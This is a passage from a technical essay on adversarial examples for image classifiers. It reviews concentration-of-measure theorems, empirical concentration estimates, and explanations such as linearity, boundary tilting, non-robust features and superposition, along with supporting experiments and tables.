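where the z's are the coordinates of the input after a rotation, and it answers "outer" if the sum exceeds 1. It is right about every point on both spheres exactly when all 500 weights lie between 0.59 and 1. Trained on an unlimited supply of fresh points, it got all 500 weights into that range, so no perturbation along either sphere could fool it. Trained on only a million points, it got most of the weights wrong, yet it still made no mistakes on 20 million random points.

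A classifier can have most of its weights wrong and still almost never give a wrong answer. Suppose 250 of the weights are 1.1 and the other 250 are 0.5. A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group of coordinates, so the weighted sum is about 0.8 and the answer is right. For a wrong answer, five sixths of the squared length would have to fall in the group with the large weights. That is more than ten standard deviations from the average, so random testing would never find such a point. An attacker can reach one by rotating a typical point 21 degrees, a distance of 0.36.

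Ordinary training isn't designed to find such cases. When Gilmer and colleagues started this network with all its weights in the correct range and then trained it, the average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps they could find errors again. The theorem assumes a nonzero error rate without explaining it. Here the reasons were too little data and a training goal that rewards being right on average.

### Errors under random noise

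For real image classifiers, geometry gives its firmest result about noisy pictures, because researchers add the noise themselves and know exactly how it spreads. Take a photograph and add independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every value. The noisy copies form a round cloud, and such a cloud obeys a rule much like the one for the sphere. If a share μ of the copies are errors, then the share of copies within distance ε of an error is at least

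Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

This reaches one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), so the median noisy copy lies within that distance of an error. Ford and colleagues used the same distance for a flat boundary. For noisy copies, the bound holds for a boundary of any shape, because a flat boundary keeps errors farthest away.

With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, this distance is again 0.23. By comparison, the noise itself has a length of about 39 in a 224×224 photograph, which has 150,528 values. If an attacker can go twice as far, about 0.47, then 99% of the noisy copies are within reach of an error.

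The proof doesn't cover the clean photograph in the middle of the cloud. Nearly all of the noisy copies lie between 38.6 and 39.0 from the photograph. A classifier could be right about everything up to 38.96 from the photograph and wrong about everything beyond. It would err on about 1% of the noisy copies, and the copies would all be close to an error, but the photograph itself would be almost 39 away from one. Ford and colleagues found that real networks do make errors near clean photographs, at about the distance that a flat boundary predicts, but geometry doesn't force this on every classifier.

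The relation also means that a classifier needs a very low error rate on noisy images to be robust on them. To keep the median noisy copy at least 0.5 from the nearest error when σ is 0.1, a classifier can make at most about three errors in ten million noisy copies. For a distance of 1.74, the length of the largest perturbation that the standard L-infinity benchmark allows for small images, the error rate would have to be below about 10^-67.

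### Theorems for inputs that fill the space

A digital image is a point in a cube, since each of its values lies between 0 and 1. The theorem that Shafahi and colleagues proved for the cube covers any classifier that gives every image a label, and it needs two numbers. One is f, the share of the cube that the classifier assigns to the category in question, which can be at most a half. The other is U, the highest density of the category's images compared with an even spread over the whole cube. Then a random image of that category either gets the wrong label already or has a point with another label within an L2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

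1 − U · (1 − Φ(a + √(2π)·ε)), where Φ(a) = 1 − f.

Suppose there are ten categories, each spread evenly over its own tenth of the cube, so that f is 0.1 and U is 10. At an L2 size of 0.5, the guarantee covers 94% of the images in a category. The formula doesn't include the number of pixels, so the guarantee at 0.5 is the same for small and large images, even though two random images are much farther apart when they have more pixels.

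The guarantee is much weaker for L-infinity. With the same ten categories, it is only 13% at 8/255. Shafahi and colleagues show that a better proof couldn't raise this figure by much. For example, if a classifier only checks whether the top left value is above 0.5, an attacker who can change each value by at most 8/255 can flip its answer only when that value is within 8/255 of 0.5, which is true of about 6% of random images.

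*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proved a more general result for every space in which measure concentrates. The theorem is about real errors, not just changes of answer, so it needs a classifier that already has a noticeable error rate. The proof has two steps. Suppose that, for any set that holds at least half of the inputs, all but a share s of inputs lie within distance b of that set, and that the classifier's error rate is greater than s.

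1. More than half of the inputs lie within b of an error. If not, the inputs farther than b from every error would make up at least half of the total. Then all but a share s of inputs would lie within b of that half, and since the errors make up more than s, at least one error would too. But that half consists of inputs with no error within b.
2. The inputs within b of an error therefore make up more than half of the total, so all but a share s of inputs lie within b of them. These inputs are at most 2b from an error.

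One case covers images whose values are all independent. If each image has 150,528 values and the classifier's error rate is 1%, an attacker can cause errors on at least 99% of the images by changing about 1,180 values in each, less than 1% of the total. Such images look like static, though. In a photograph, each value is usually close to its neighbours. Mahloujifar and colleagues left it to later work to find out whether measure concentrates for natural images.

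In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) avoided assumptions about the data by counting every possible image equally. Their theorem applies to any category that contains at most half of all possible images. For 224×224 colour images, an attacker can change the classifier's answer for more than 99% of the images in such a category by altering about 630 of the 150,528 values. If the attacker may alter all of the values slightly, an L2 change of 6.3 is enough, while the L2 distance between two random images is about 158.

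No classifier design can get far past these limits. Dai and Gifford show that, for a given colour depth, a classifier that adds up all the values in an image and checks whether it is brighter than mid-grey comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness. Such a classifier has little practical use, which suggests that robustness averaged over all possible images is not quite the property people want.

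Counting every image equally also changes what a typical member of a category looks like. Among the images that people would call a cat, those with static far outnumber clean photographs. Each photograph has vastly more copies with heavy static than with light static, so in almost all of these images the cat is probably only just visible, and so a small change can push them out of the category. The clean photographs are such a tiny fraction that they could all be among the exceptions that the theorem allows.

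### Applying the bound to people

Dai and Gifford point out that a theorem about every classifier must also cover people. They imagine a person in a room who looks at each new image on a screen and picks a label from a list, or none. A computer stores the answer and repeats it whenever that image comes back. Every possible image therefore gets one fixed answer, so the theorem applies. If the person leaves at least half of all possible images unlabelled, which seems a safe assumption because nearly all of them are static, a small change can turn most of the labelled images into unlabelled ones.

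Their example is a parachute drawn in thin lines over a photograph, which alters few of the photograph's pixel values but is visible to anybody. A change that is small by the theorem's measure can therefore be easy to notice. People who see a parachute in the altered picture are also correct, because it contains one. When people supply the reference labels, a change in their answer usually means that the correct answer has changed. The bound shows that, counting all images equally, most images in people's categories are close to a category boundary, but it doesn't show that people make errors there.

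The stored answers raise another problem, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose somebody calls an image a cat on 90% of viewings, and does the same for all very similar images. About 38 million images differ from the original in a single value. If the computer stores one answer for each, nearly four million of those answers will be something other than "cat". The stored classifier then looks extremely fragile, since changing one value can flip its answer, even though none of these changes affected the person.

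Lapses of attention break the argument in a more basic way, because all of the proofs that start from an error rate assume that the errors belong to particular inputs. A person who presses the wrong button on one picture in a hundred, regardless of the picture, has an error rate of 1%, but no picture is harder than any other, so an attacker can't make an error more likely by changing the picture. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) say in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* that their definition doesn't apply when the correct label itself can vary, and Dai and Gifford leave graded answers to future work.

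You could repair the argument by taking the answer that a person gives most often to each image, which is again a fixed classifier, so the theorems apply. Suppose that a person's most frequent answer is wrong on 1% of copies of a large photograph with added noise of σ = 0.5. Then the median noisy copy lies within 1.2 of one that the person usually gets wrong. A change of 1.2 spread evenly over the photograph's 150,528 values alters each by less than one brightness step, so nobody would see it.

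This suggests that people have adversarial perturbations, at least for very noisy pictures, in the sense that a small change to the picture can alter their most frequent answer. That can happen when the share of "cat" answers falls from 51% to 49%, a shift an experimenter could hardly detect, and the theorem sets no minimum size for the shift. Showing that a tiny change takes people from nearly always right to nearly always wrong would take experiments establishing that there is a noticeable share of the inputs that people nearly always get wrong.

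### How tightly photographs are packed

The word "concentrated" has two nearly opposite meanings in this literature. Concentration of measure means that almost every point is close to any set of reasonable size, which is bad for robustness. Data are also called concentrated when the images of a category occupy a tiny part of the cube, which makes robustness possible. I'll call such data "packed" instead.

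The theorem for the cube also shows how tightly packed a category's images must be for a classifier to be robust on them. Suppose a classifier of any design gives a category a tenth of the cube and correctly labels 90% of the category's images, with no other label within a distance of 1.74 of them. Then U must be at least about 10^8, which means that somewhere in the cube the category's images are at least about a hundred million times as dense as they would be if spread evenly.

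Photographs pass this test easily. Suppose that, in a small picture of a cat, you could always narrow each of the 3,072 values to half of its full range from the values before it. Even this very modest amount of order confines the pictures to 1/2^3072 of the cube, so U is at least 2^3072, or about 10^925. The theorem then gives no guarantee until ε is above 25, which is more than the typical distance between two images of random noise.

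Tight packing makes a robust classifier possible but doesn't guarantee one. If the cat images and the dog images each filled a very thin sheet, and the two sheets lay 0.1 apart, the boundary of every accurate classifier would have to pass between them, within 0.1 of both.

Shafahi and colleagues also used their theory to question the common belief that images are vulnerable because they have many dimensions. They enlarged MNIST, a collection of 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits, by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. With 2×2 blocks, the images have four times as many dimensions, and the distances between them double. They proved that the perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier doubles too, so the extra dimensions make no real difference to vulnerability.

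Standard networks became easier to fool on the enlarged digits. With adversarial training this effect disappeared, and the perturbation the networks could tolerate doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts. The standard networks were therefore weaker because of how they were trained. Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 56×56 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of dimensions. Networks were much easier to fool on the photographs, even after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that this is partly because photographs are more varied and so less tightly packed. That may be right, but their experiment can't distinguish a limit on all classifiers from the difficulty of training one on photographs.

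### Measuring concentration in real image collections

One can test whether measure concentrates for a collection of photographs by choosing 5% of them to be a classifier's errors, so that as few of the others as possible lie within the perturbation size allowed to the attacker. If measure concentrates, most photographs will be close to an error however the 5% are chosen. If even one choice leaves few photographs close to an error, no theorem based on concentration alone can show that every classifier with that error rate must be more vulnerable.

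Gilmer and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. They found a region that holds 1% of the digits and lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3. Errors on this data could therefore be about five times as far away as that network's were.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a more systematic search in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. For L-infinity attacks, they covered the densest clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region, so the errors fall on unusual images with few others near them. For L2 attacks, they built the error region out of balls. Prescott and colleagues later used a single flat cut across a direction in which the images vary a lot compared with how much the attacker can change them.

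The table compares these imaginary error regions with the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues. The last column gives the adversarial risk, which is the share of pictures that are already misclassified or that an attacker can alter so that they are.

| Collection and attack size | Error region or network | Error rate without attack | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | Best region made with boxes (2019) | 5.9% | 18.1% |
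| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | Best region made with a flat cut (2021) | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | Region made with boxes, higher error rate (2019) | 14.2% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | Trained network | 12.7% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.49 | Best region made with balls (2019) | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | Region made with boxes (2019) | 1.35% | 8.3% |
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | Best region made with a flat cut (2021) | 1.25% | 1.75% |
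| MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | Trained network | 1.2% | 10.7% |

The 18.1% and the 6.3% both describe hypothetical classifiers with an error rate of about 5%. The later search found a way to arrange the errors so that small perturbations reach them from fewer images. The trained network had a higher error rate, so its 53.0% should be compared with the 29.2% for a region of similar size. Even by the weaker search's estimate, concentration accounts for little more than half of the network's adversarial risk.

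On the digits, the 2019 figures were 8.3% for the region and 10.7% for the network, so Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that the network was close to the best possible. Two years later, the flat cut lowered the limit to 1.75%, which overturned that conclusion.

Prescott and colleagues' test on artificial noise, for which they knew the right answer, gives good reason to trust the flat cut over the boxes. A region holding half of that noise must come within the allowed distance of at least 84.13% of it. The flat cut gave 84.18%, while the boxes gave 100%.

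Photographs are distributed very differently from static. If images filled the cube evenly, as static does, any region holding 5.1% of them would have at least 34% within an L2 distance of 0.49. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the best such region has 5.8% within that distance, so the attacker gains less than one percentage point instead of almost 30.

These are estimates from samples, and they show only that a good arrangement of errors exists. The corresponding classifier would have to label every picture outside the region correctly, and nobody knows whether any learning method could produce one. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge this and add that other obstacles might still prevent robustness, although concentration of measure does not at these attack sizes.

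Adversarial training also suggests that standard image classifiers are not at the theoretical limit. On the two spheres, a classifier at that limit can increase the distance from inputs to their nearest errors only by making fewer errors. On real images, Gilmer and colleagues note, adversarial training has increased robustness without reducing the ordinary error rate.

### Why photographs escape the theorems

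Photographs vary a great deal in a few directions and hardly at all in most others, which loosens the limit that the theorem of Prescott and colleagues places on the distance to an error. For inputs that follow a bell curve in every direction, that limit grows with the spread in the widest direction. Suppose that each of the 3,072 values in a small photograph has a standard deviation of 0.25, for a total variance of 192. If that variance were spread equally over all 3,072 directions, half of the pictures would lie within 0.41 of any region holding 5% of them. If ten directions shared all of it equally, each would have a standard deviation of 4.4, and the median picture could be 7.2 away from such a region. Real photographs are closer to the second case, since Salvatore and colleagues measured a participation ratio (the effective number of directions in which the data vary) of about 10 for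 the photographs in a category.

A classifier gets the benefit only if its errors lie far out along one of the wide directions. Gilmer and colleagues show what happens otherwise, using handwritten digits. They placed a boundary across a direction in which the digits hardly vary, so that only one digit in 10,000 fell on the far side. The average distance from a digit to that region was 0.084. The region with an average distance of 6.59 contained a hundred times as many digits. So for the same set of images, rarer errors can be much closer, depending on where the classifier puts its boundary.

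Mahloujifar and colleagues mention image generators as a way to apply their results to photographs. Suppose a program turns random numbers that follow a bell curve into realistic photographs, and a small change in the random numbers changes the picture by at most L times as much. Measure concentrates for the random numbers, so if a classifier gets 5% of the pictures wrong, half of the random inputs lie within a distance of 1.6 of one whose picture it misclassifies. Half of the pictures are then within 1.6·L of a misclassified picture. If L is small, this guarantees nearby errors on realistic pictures.

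The measurements on CIFAR-10 limit how much this can achieve. If such a program produced those photographs, L would have to be at least about 8. With a smaller L, more than 5.8% of the photographs would lie within 0.49 of any region that holds 5.1% of them. With L = 8, the guaranteed distance is about 13, more than seven times the greatest length the L-infinity benchmark allows.

### Which of the four claims survive

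Most of these proofs assume that the classifier makes errors. The theorems about error regions require an error rate above zero, which fails for the simple network on the two spheres because it had no errors on the task it learned. The proofs by Shafahi and colleagues and by Dai and Gifford don't require any errors, but they show only that some nearby input gets a different answer, which is also true of a perfect classifier.

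None of the proofs supports or requires the extent claim. On the 500-dimensional sphere, nearly every point is close to an error even when errors cover only a millionth of the surface.

The proofs that errors must lie close to inputs apply to images of random static, points on a high-dimensional sphere, and noisy copies of a photograph, provided that the classifier's errors belong to particular inputs and aren't too rare. Standard networks also have errors within the usual attack sizes of clean photographs, but measurements rule out concentration of measure as the reason. The explanation must be where the networks place their decision boundaries.

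The theorems don't support the shared-error claim, because they limit only how far away the errors are. On the sphere, one classifier's errors could form a small cap around the north pole and another's a small cap around the south pole.

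## Explanations that blame current networks and their training

If geometry doesn't force errors to lie close to photographs, then something about the networks, their training or the photographs must cause those errors. Researchers disagree about the cause, and each proposed cause predicts the flaw in a different set of learners. For example, a fault in how networks add up pixel values would not affect a learner that doesn't add them up, whereas misleading patterns in the photographs would affect any learner that learned from the same photographs and could detect those patterns.

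### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity. The simplest classifier multiplies each value in an image by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is high enough. Suppose a photograph has 150,528 values and every weight has a size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker who can change each value by one brightness step, 1/255, raises the values with positive weights and lowers the others. All the changes then push the total the same way, and it shifts by

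150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If each value goes up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

Classifiers of this kind usually convert the total into a probability with an S-shaped curve. On the usual curve, adding 5.9 to the total can raise the probability of "yes" from 5% to 95%, while adding 0.015 barely changes it.

Engineers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train, although the networks as a whole are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit image further and further along the direction of their one-step attack and recorded the network's score for each digit. The scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of distances. The errors therefore fill broad regions, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had guessed that they were scattered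 like the rational numbers.

A radial basis function (RBF) network, by contrast, compares an image with stored templates and responds strongly only when the image is close to one of them. The one-step attack still made such a network misclassify 55.4% of digits, but the network's average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits.

The contrast was even greater on random static. A standard digit network gave some digit a probability above 50% for 98% of the static images. A simple linear classifier did so for 60% and the RBF network for none. So linearity could explain widespread errors as well as errors close to real images, but only in learners that rely on weighted sums. The RBF network, however, copes badly with ordinary variation in how a digit looks. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried deeper versions, but the ones that resisted perturbations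 fit their training data poorly.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that adding up small changes across pixels leaves out the image's own contribution to the classifier's total, which also grows with the number of pixels. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, trained a linear classifier on each version, and found that the one for the larger images was no easier to fool. The L2 size of the change needed to fool the classifier on 99% of the digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but the change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases.

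Whether the objection works depends on the pattern of the weights. Suppose each value in the photograph differs from mid-grey by 0.25. If the positive and negative weights match the light and dark areas of the picture, the photograph contributes 376 to the total, and the attacker's 5.9 hardly matters. If the weights resemble random noise, the photograph typically contributes only about 1, and the attacker's 5.9 is much larger. Having many pixels is therefore not enough for the linear explanation, which also needs a reason why training would produce weights that have so little to do with the picture.

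Tanay and Griffin also built an image set on which a linear classifier has no adversarial perturbations. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one category and white in the other. After training on 5,000 images from each category, the classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. The shortest way to change its answer was to turn the black half grey and then white, which changes the correct answer too.

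### Boundaries that lean towards the data

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that a decision boundary can separate the training images well and still pass very close to them. Suppose the examples of one category lie 1 unit to the left of a vertical line and those of the other lie 1 unit to the right, and their heights vary by only about 0.001. The vertical line separates them and is 1 unit from every example. If the line tilts until it is almost horizontal, with the equation x + 100y = 0, it still separates the examples, because an example would need a height ten times the usual variation to end up on the wrong side. But the line is now only about 0.01 from every example.

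An image space with thousands of dimensions has many directions in which photographs hardly vary, and a classifier's boundary can tilt along any of them with almost no loss of accuracy. For data that vary a thousand times as much in one direction as in another, Tanay and Griffin calculated that turning the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees changes the classifier's answer for only 0.2% of the data. Random noise rarely pushes an image across the boundary, because a random change in thousands of dimensions hardly ever points towards it.

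Training can tilt a classifier's boundary when it fits mistakes in the data. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of their half-black and half-white images with static, so that no sensible rule could get every training label right. They trained a linear classifier on these images with regularisation, a penalty that limits how much the boundary adjusts to individual examples. It misclassified 2.2% of the training images and stayed robust. Without the penalty, the linear classifier fitted every training image, including the static, but its boundary tilted sharply and barely visible, noise-like perturbations could fool it.

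The same pattern appeared with real digits. With a strong penalty, the direction the classifier used to tell 3s from 7s was about 4 degrees away from the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. With a weak penalty, it was about 83 degrees away. The error rate on new digits was lowest at a penalty between these two, so the most extreme tilting didn't improve accuracy.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows that a deep network can fail in the same way. Nakkiran used images that were either all black, with every value near −1, or all white, with every value near 1, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A linear classifier can separate the two kinds even if an attacker changes every value by up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each value by 0.01 then flipped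 the network's answer on almost every new image. When he stopped training after a single pass through the images, the network was robust.

Tilting is a risk for any learner that has more freedom than its data can constrain and no strong bias toward a boundary far from the data. Many networks fit this description, but not every possible learner does.

### Predictive patterns that people don't use

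Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many errors come from patterns in photographs that really do predict the category but mean nothing to people. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two categories, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

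average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robust if it still agrees with the label after the worst permitted perturbation δ of each image:

average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature is a useful feature that fails the robustness condition. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor a cat's ears over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

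Ilyas and colleagues tested this by relabelling images:

1. They trained a standard network on CIFAR-10.
2. They picked a wrong category for each training image. In one version they picked it at random, and in another they always took the next category on the list.
3. They perturbed the image slightly until the network assigned it to the wrong category.
4. They gave the perturbed image the wrong category as its label, so that to a person the whole collection looked mislabelled.
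5. They trained a new network on nothing but these images.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

In the version that used the next category, with perturbations of L2 size 0.5, the new network classified 43.7% of the ordinary photographs correctly, according to Nakkiran, compared with 10% for guessing. A network that had learned from the visible content would have done worse than guessing, because in training every picture of a dog was labeled "frog". The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target categories.

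Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that when labels are chosen at random, the perturbations also add faint traces of robust features. He showed that these traces can account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%. The objection is weaker when the labels are shifted by one, because the visible content then strongly favors the wrong answer.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. They altered an unrelated picture until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to a chosen training image, then gave it that image's label. Networks with standard training on these altered images had some robustness to small perturbations. But when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, accuracy against perturbations of size 8/255 was only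 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They concluded that the altered images still contained non-robust features.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, adversarial vulnerability is a mismatch between the patterns that predict the label and the patterns people notice. They call it a "human-centric phenomenon". Their account predicts this vulnerability in any learner, whatever its design, that can detect predictive patterns people miss, unless its training penalizes using them.

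### Errors that carry no such patterns

Nakkiran replied that some adversarial perturbations contain no useful features. An ordinary search for a perturbation moves the image towards the wrong category, so the perturbation may include real features of that category. To avoid this, he searched for a change that would make one network give the wrong answer while ten others, trained on the same task from different random starting weights, still gave the right one.

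He then repeated the version of the relabelling experiment that uses the next category. The table gives his results. The third column shows how often a perturbation made for one network caused a newly trained network to output the same wrong category. The last two columns describe a network trained on the relabelled images.

| Search and perturbation size | Fooled the original network | Fooled a new network | Gave the correct label on ordinary photographs | Gave the next label on the list |
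|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the original network almost as often as ordinary ones did, but they hardly ever fooled a new network. A network trained on them learned only from the visible content, so it classified most dogs as "frog", as they were labeled in its training data. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result but answered that they had never claimed all adversarial perturbations use predictive features, and that the ones that do would remain even if the others were removed.

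To find out how common each kind is, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked how much a perturbation changed the copies' average answer. If it barely changed, they called the perturbation a bug of the original network. For standard networks, a sizeable share of the smallest successful perturbations were bugs, while most of the larger ones used features that the copies shared. The researchers note that there is probably no sharp line between the two kinds.

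The bugs were also fragile. After slight rotation, cropping or recolouring, images made with Nakkiran's search kept their wrong label only 4% of the time, and 86% of them went back to the correct label. Ordinary adversarial images with changes of up to 16/255 kept their wrong label 95% of the time. Adversarially trained networks resisted the bugs very well. Attackers could still fool them by changing shared features, but on CIFAR-10 this took changes of about 32/255, four times the usual limit.

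### Why perturbations transfer between networks

A perturbation transfers when it is made for one network and also fools another. Transfer is hard to explain if the errors are random defects. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares such defects to bugs in a hastily written program and remarks that different networks often give an adversarial image the same wrong label. Independent programmers would be unlikely to make so many identical mistakes.

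Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks trained on the same task learn similar weights. The weights are similar because they reflect real regularities in the data. A perturbation also only has to go far enough in roughly the right direction, rather than reach an exact point, and that direction is similar for similar networks.

To test this, they made adversarial digits for a deep network and gave them to two simpler classifiers. When both the deep network and a linear classifier were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and an RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. Random guesses among the nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time. So the deep network shares a good deal of its error even with a classifier of very different design, but less than with the linear classifier, which also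 relies on weighted sums.

Non-robust features explain the same facts. If a faint texture predicts "cat" in the training photographs, two networks will probably both learn it, and a perturbation that adds the texture will fool them. Nakkiran's result fits this well, since a new network learned nothing from the perturbations that failed to transfer.

Random defects therefore exist, but they can't account for most of the adversarial examples that an ordinary search finds. The errors these networks share must have a common cause, and the networks also share their data, their training goal and much of their design. Transfer between networks is evidence of shared errors only among learners that are similar in these ways. It gives no reason to expect the same errors in people, whose visual systems developed under different pressures and from different data.

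### What random weights guarantee

Some of the vulnerability is present before training begins. Networks start with random weights, and mathematicians have proved that in many such networks typical inputs lie close to a decision boundary. The simplest example is a single weighted sum of an image's d pixel values, where the weights form a random vector of length 1. When d is large, this vector is nearly perpendicular to any given image x, so the sum is only about ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. Moving the image that far in the right direction brings the sum to zero, where the classification changes. If the pixel values have a typical size of 0.5, ‖x‖ is about 0.5√d, so the distance is about 0.5 however many pixels there are.

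Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that a perturbation of the order of ‖x‖/√d is enough to change a random convolutional network's answer. A single step along the gradient does this with a probability of at least 95%. Earlier theorems had established roughly the same distance for deep networks in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Most image classifiers, however, have been convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. An earlier theorem covered convolutional networks, but it allowed larger perturbations and gave no practical way to find them.

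The core of the proof is three bounds that hold with high probability. The network's score for the image is at most a in absolute value, the slope of the score there is at least C, and the slope changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The slope therefore stays at least 2C/3 over that distance, so moving 2a/C downhill lowers the score by at least 4a/3. This is more than a, so a positive score becomes negative and the classification changes.

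The theorem requires that the network have a fixed number of layers, that the layers not widen too quickly, and that each unit respond smoothly to its input. The last condition rules out the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for any negative input, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result holds for it too. More importantly, a network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so its answers are arbitrary. The theorem is therefore about changes in the network's answers, not about errors.

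Training can leave the boundary close to the examples even when a more distant boundary would separate them. Take a linear classifier for two categories that differ along a single direction, with one category at −5 and the other at 5. Training gives that direction a weight of 1. If that were the only weight, the boundary would be 5 units from every example. Suppose there are also 3,071 other directions in which every example has the value zero, and the random starting weights there have a typical size of 0.1. As with the earlier learner that had two weights, gradient training leaves those weights unchanged. The full weight vector then has a length of about 5.6, so the boundary is 5/5.6, or about 0.9, from every example. A penalty on large weights would shrink the unused weights and move the boundary back towards a distance of 5.

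Leftover random weights are one possible cause of tilted boundaries, and a change in training would remove them. Nothing in the design of a deep network rules out such a fix. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a network with a single hidden layer can represent a function that resists perturbations if the layer is large enough. Adversarial training also makes networks more robust without changing their design.

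### Features that share neurons

A more recent explanation concerns how networks store what they have learned. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons and the patterns overlap a little. Researchers call this superposition. The overlaps cause interference, meaning that activating one feature slightly changes the network's reading of others.

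Suppose a layer of 100 neurons represents 1,000 features as random patterns. Two such patterns typically overlap by about 0.1, positive or negative. If an attacker changes each of the other 999 features by just 0.02, always in the direction that raises the layer's reading of the "cat" feature, that reading rises by about 1.6. A real cat would raise it by only 1, if a fully present feature counts as 1. If the directions were random, the reading would typically change by only 0.06. The small changes add up across features in the same way that they add up across pixels in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument.

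Small artificial networks make interference between features easy to see, but they can make it look more important than it is. A one-layer network that gives every feature its own neuron has no interference by construction, because a change to one feature can't affect the reading of another. Comparing it with a network whose features share neurons doesn't measure how much of the error in a real image classifier comes from sharing.

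Superposition also cannot explain transfer on its own. If each network packed its features together at random, two networks would have different overlaps, and a perturbation that exploited one network's overlaps would usually fail against the other. For perturbations to transfer, the training data must push different networks towards similar arrangements. The explanation could apply to any learner with more features than units to store them in, including a brain. How much harm the overlaps do depends on which features share units and how the learner reads them.

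### A test in which the best classifier is robust

With ordinary photographs, nobody knows how robust the best possible classifier would be, so a fragile network might be doing as well as any classifier can. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, avoided this problem by making images for which they could compute the best classifier. They sorted photographs of faces and handwritten digits into pairs of categories, such as smiling and not smiling, fitted a mathematical model to each category, and drew new images from the models. These images were slightly blurry but realistic. Because the exact probability of each image in each category is known, the best classifier picks the category in which the image is more probable, and no other classifier can be more accurate.

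Each model describes a category as a set of flat, low-dimensional sheets in image space, plus a little noise in every direction. Richardson and Weiss proved that the best classifier is robust if the noise is equally small in both categories and the sheets have matching spreads. In the limit of very small noise, that classifier picks the category with the closest sheet. If the sheets of different categories are at least d apart, almost every image lies next to a sheet of its own category and at least d from any sheet of the other. A perturbation changes each distance by at most its own length, so one shorter than d/2 can't change the classification, regardless of the number of pixels.

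They also proved that the most accurate possible classifier can be fragile. Suppose that two categories of images have the same average in one direction, but the first has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the second has a standard deviation of 1. Considering that direction alone, any image more than about 0.03 from the average is more likely to belong to the second category. The most accurate classifier must therefore put its boundary so close to the images of the first category that a small change can push them across it.

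For their main test, Richardson and Weiss made 15 pairs of categories that approximately meet the conditions for the best possible classifier to be robust. They trained a convolutional network and two kinds of support vector machine on each pair. A support vector machine is trained to leave the widest possible gap between its boundary and the training examples. The linear kind has a flat boundary. The RBF kind classifies an image by its closeness to stored training images, so its boundary can curve. The table gives the average L2 size of the perturbations that changed a correct answer. For faces, perturbations below about 1.5 are almost invisible, while those around 3 are obvious.

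| Task | Best possible classifier | Convolutional network | Linear support vector machine | RBF support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Glasses or not | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy make-up or not | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| 0 or 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
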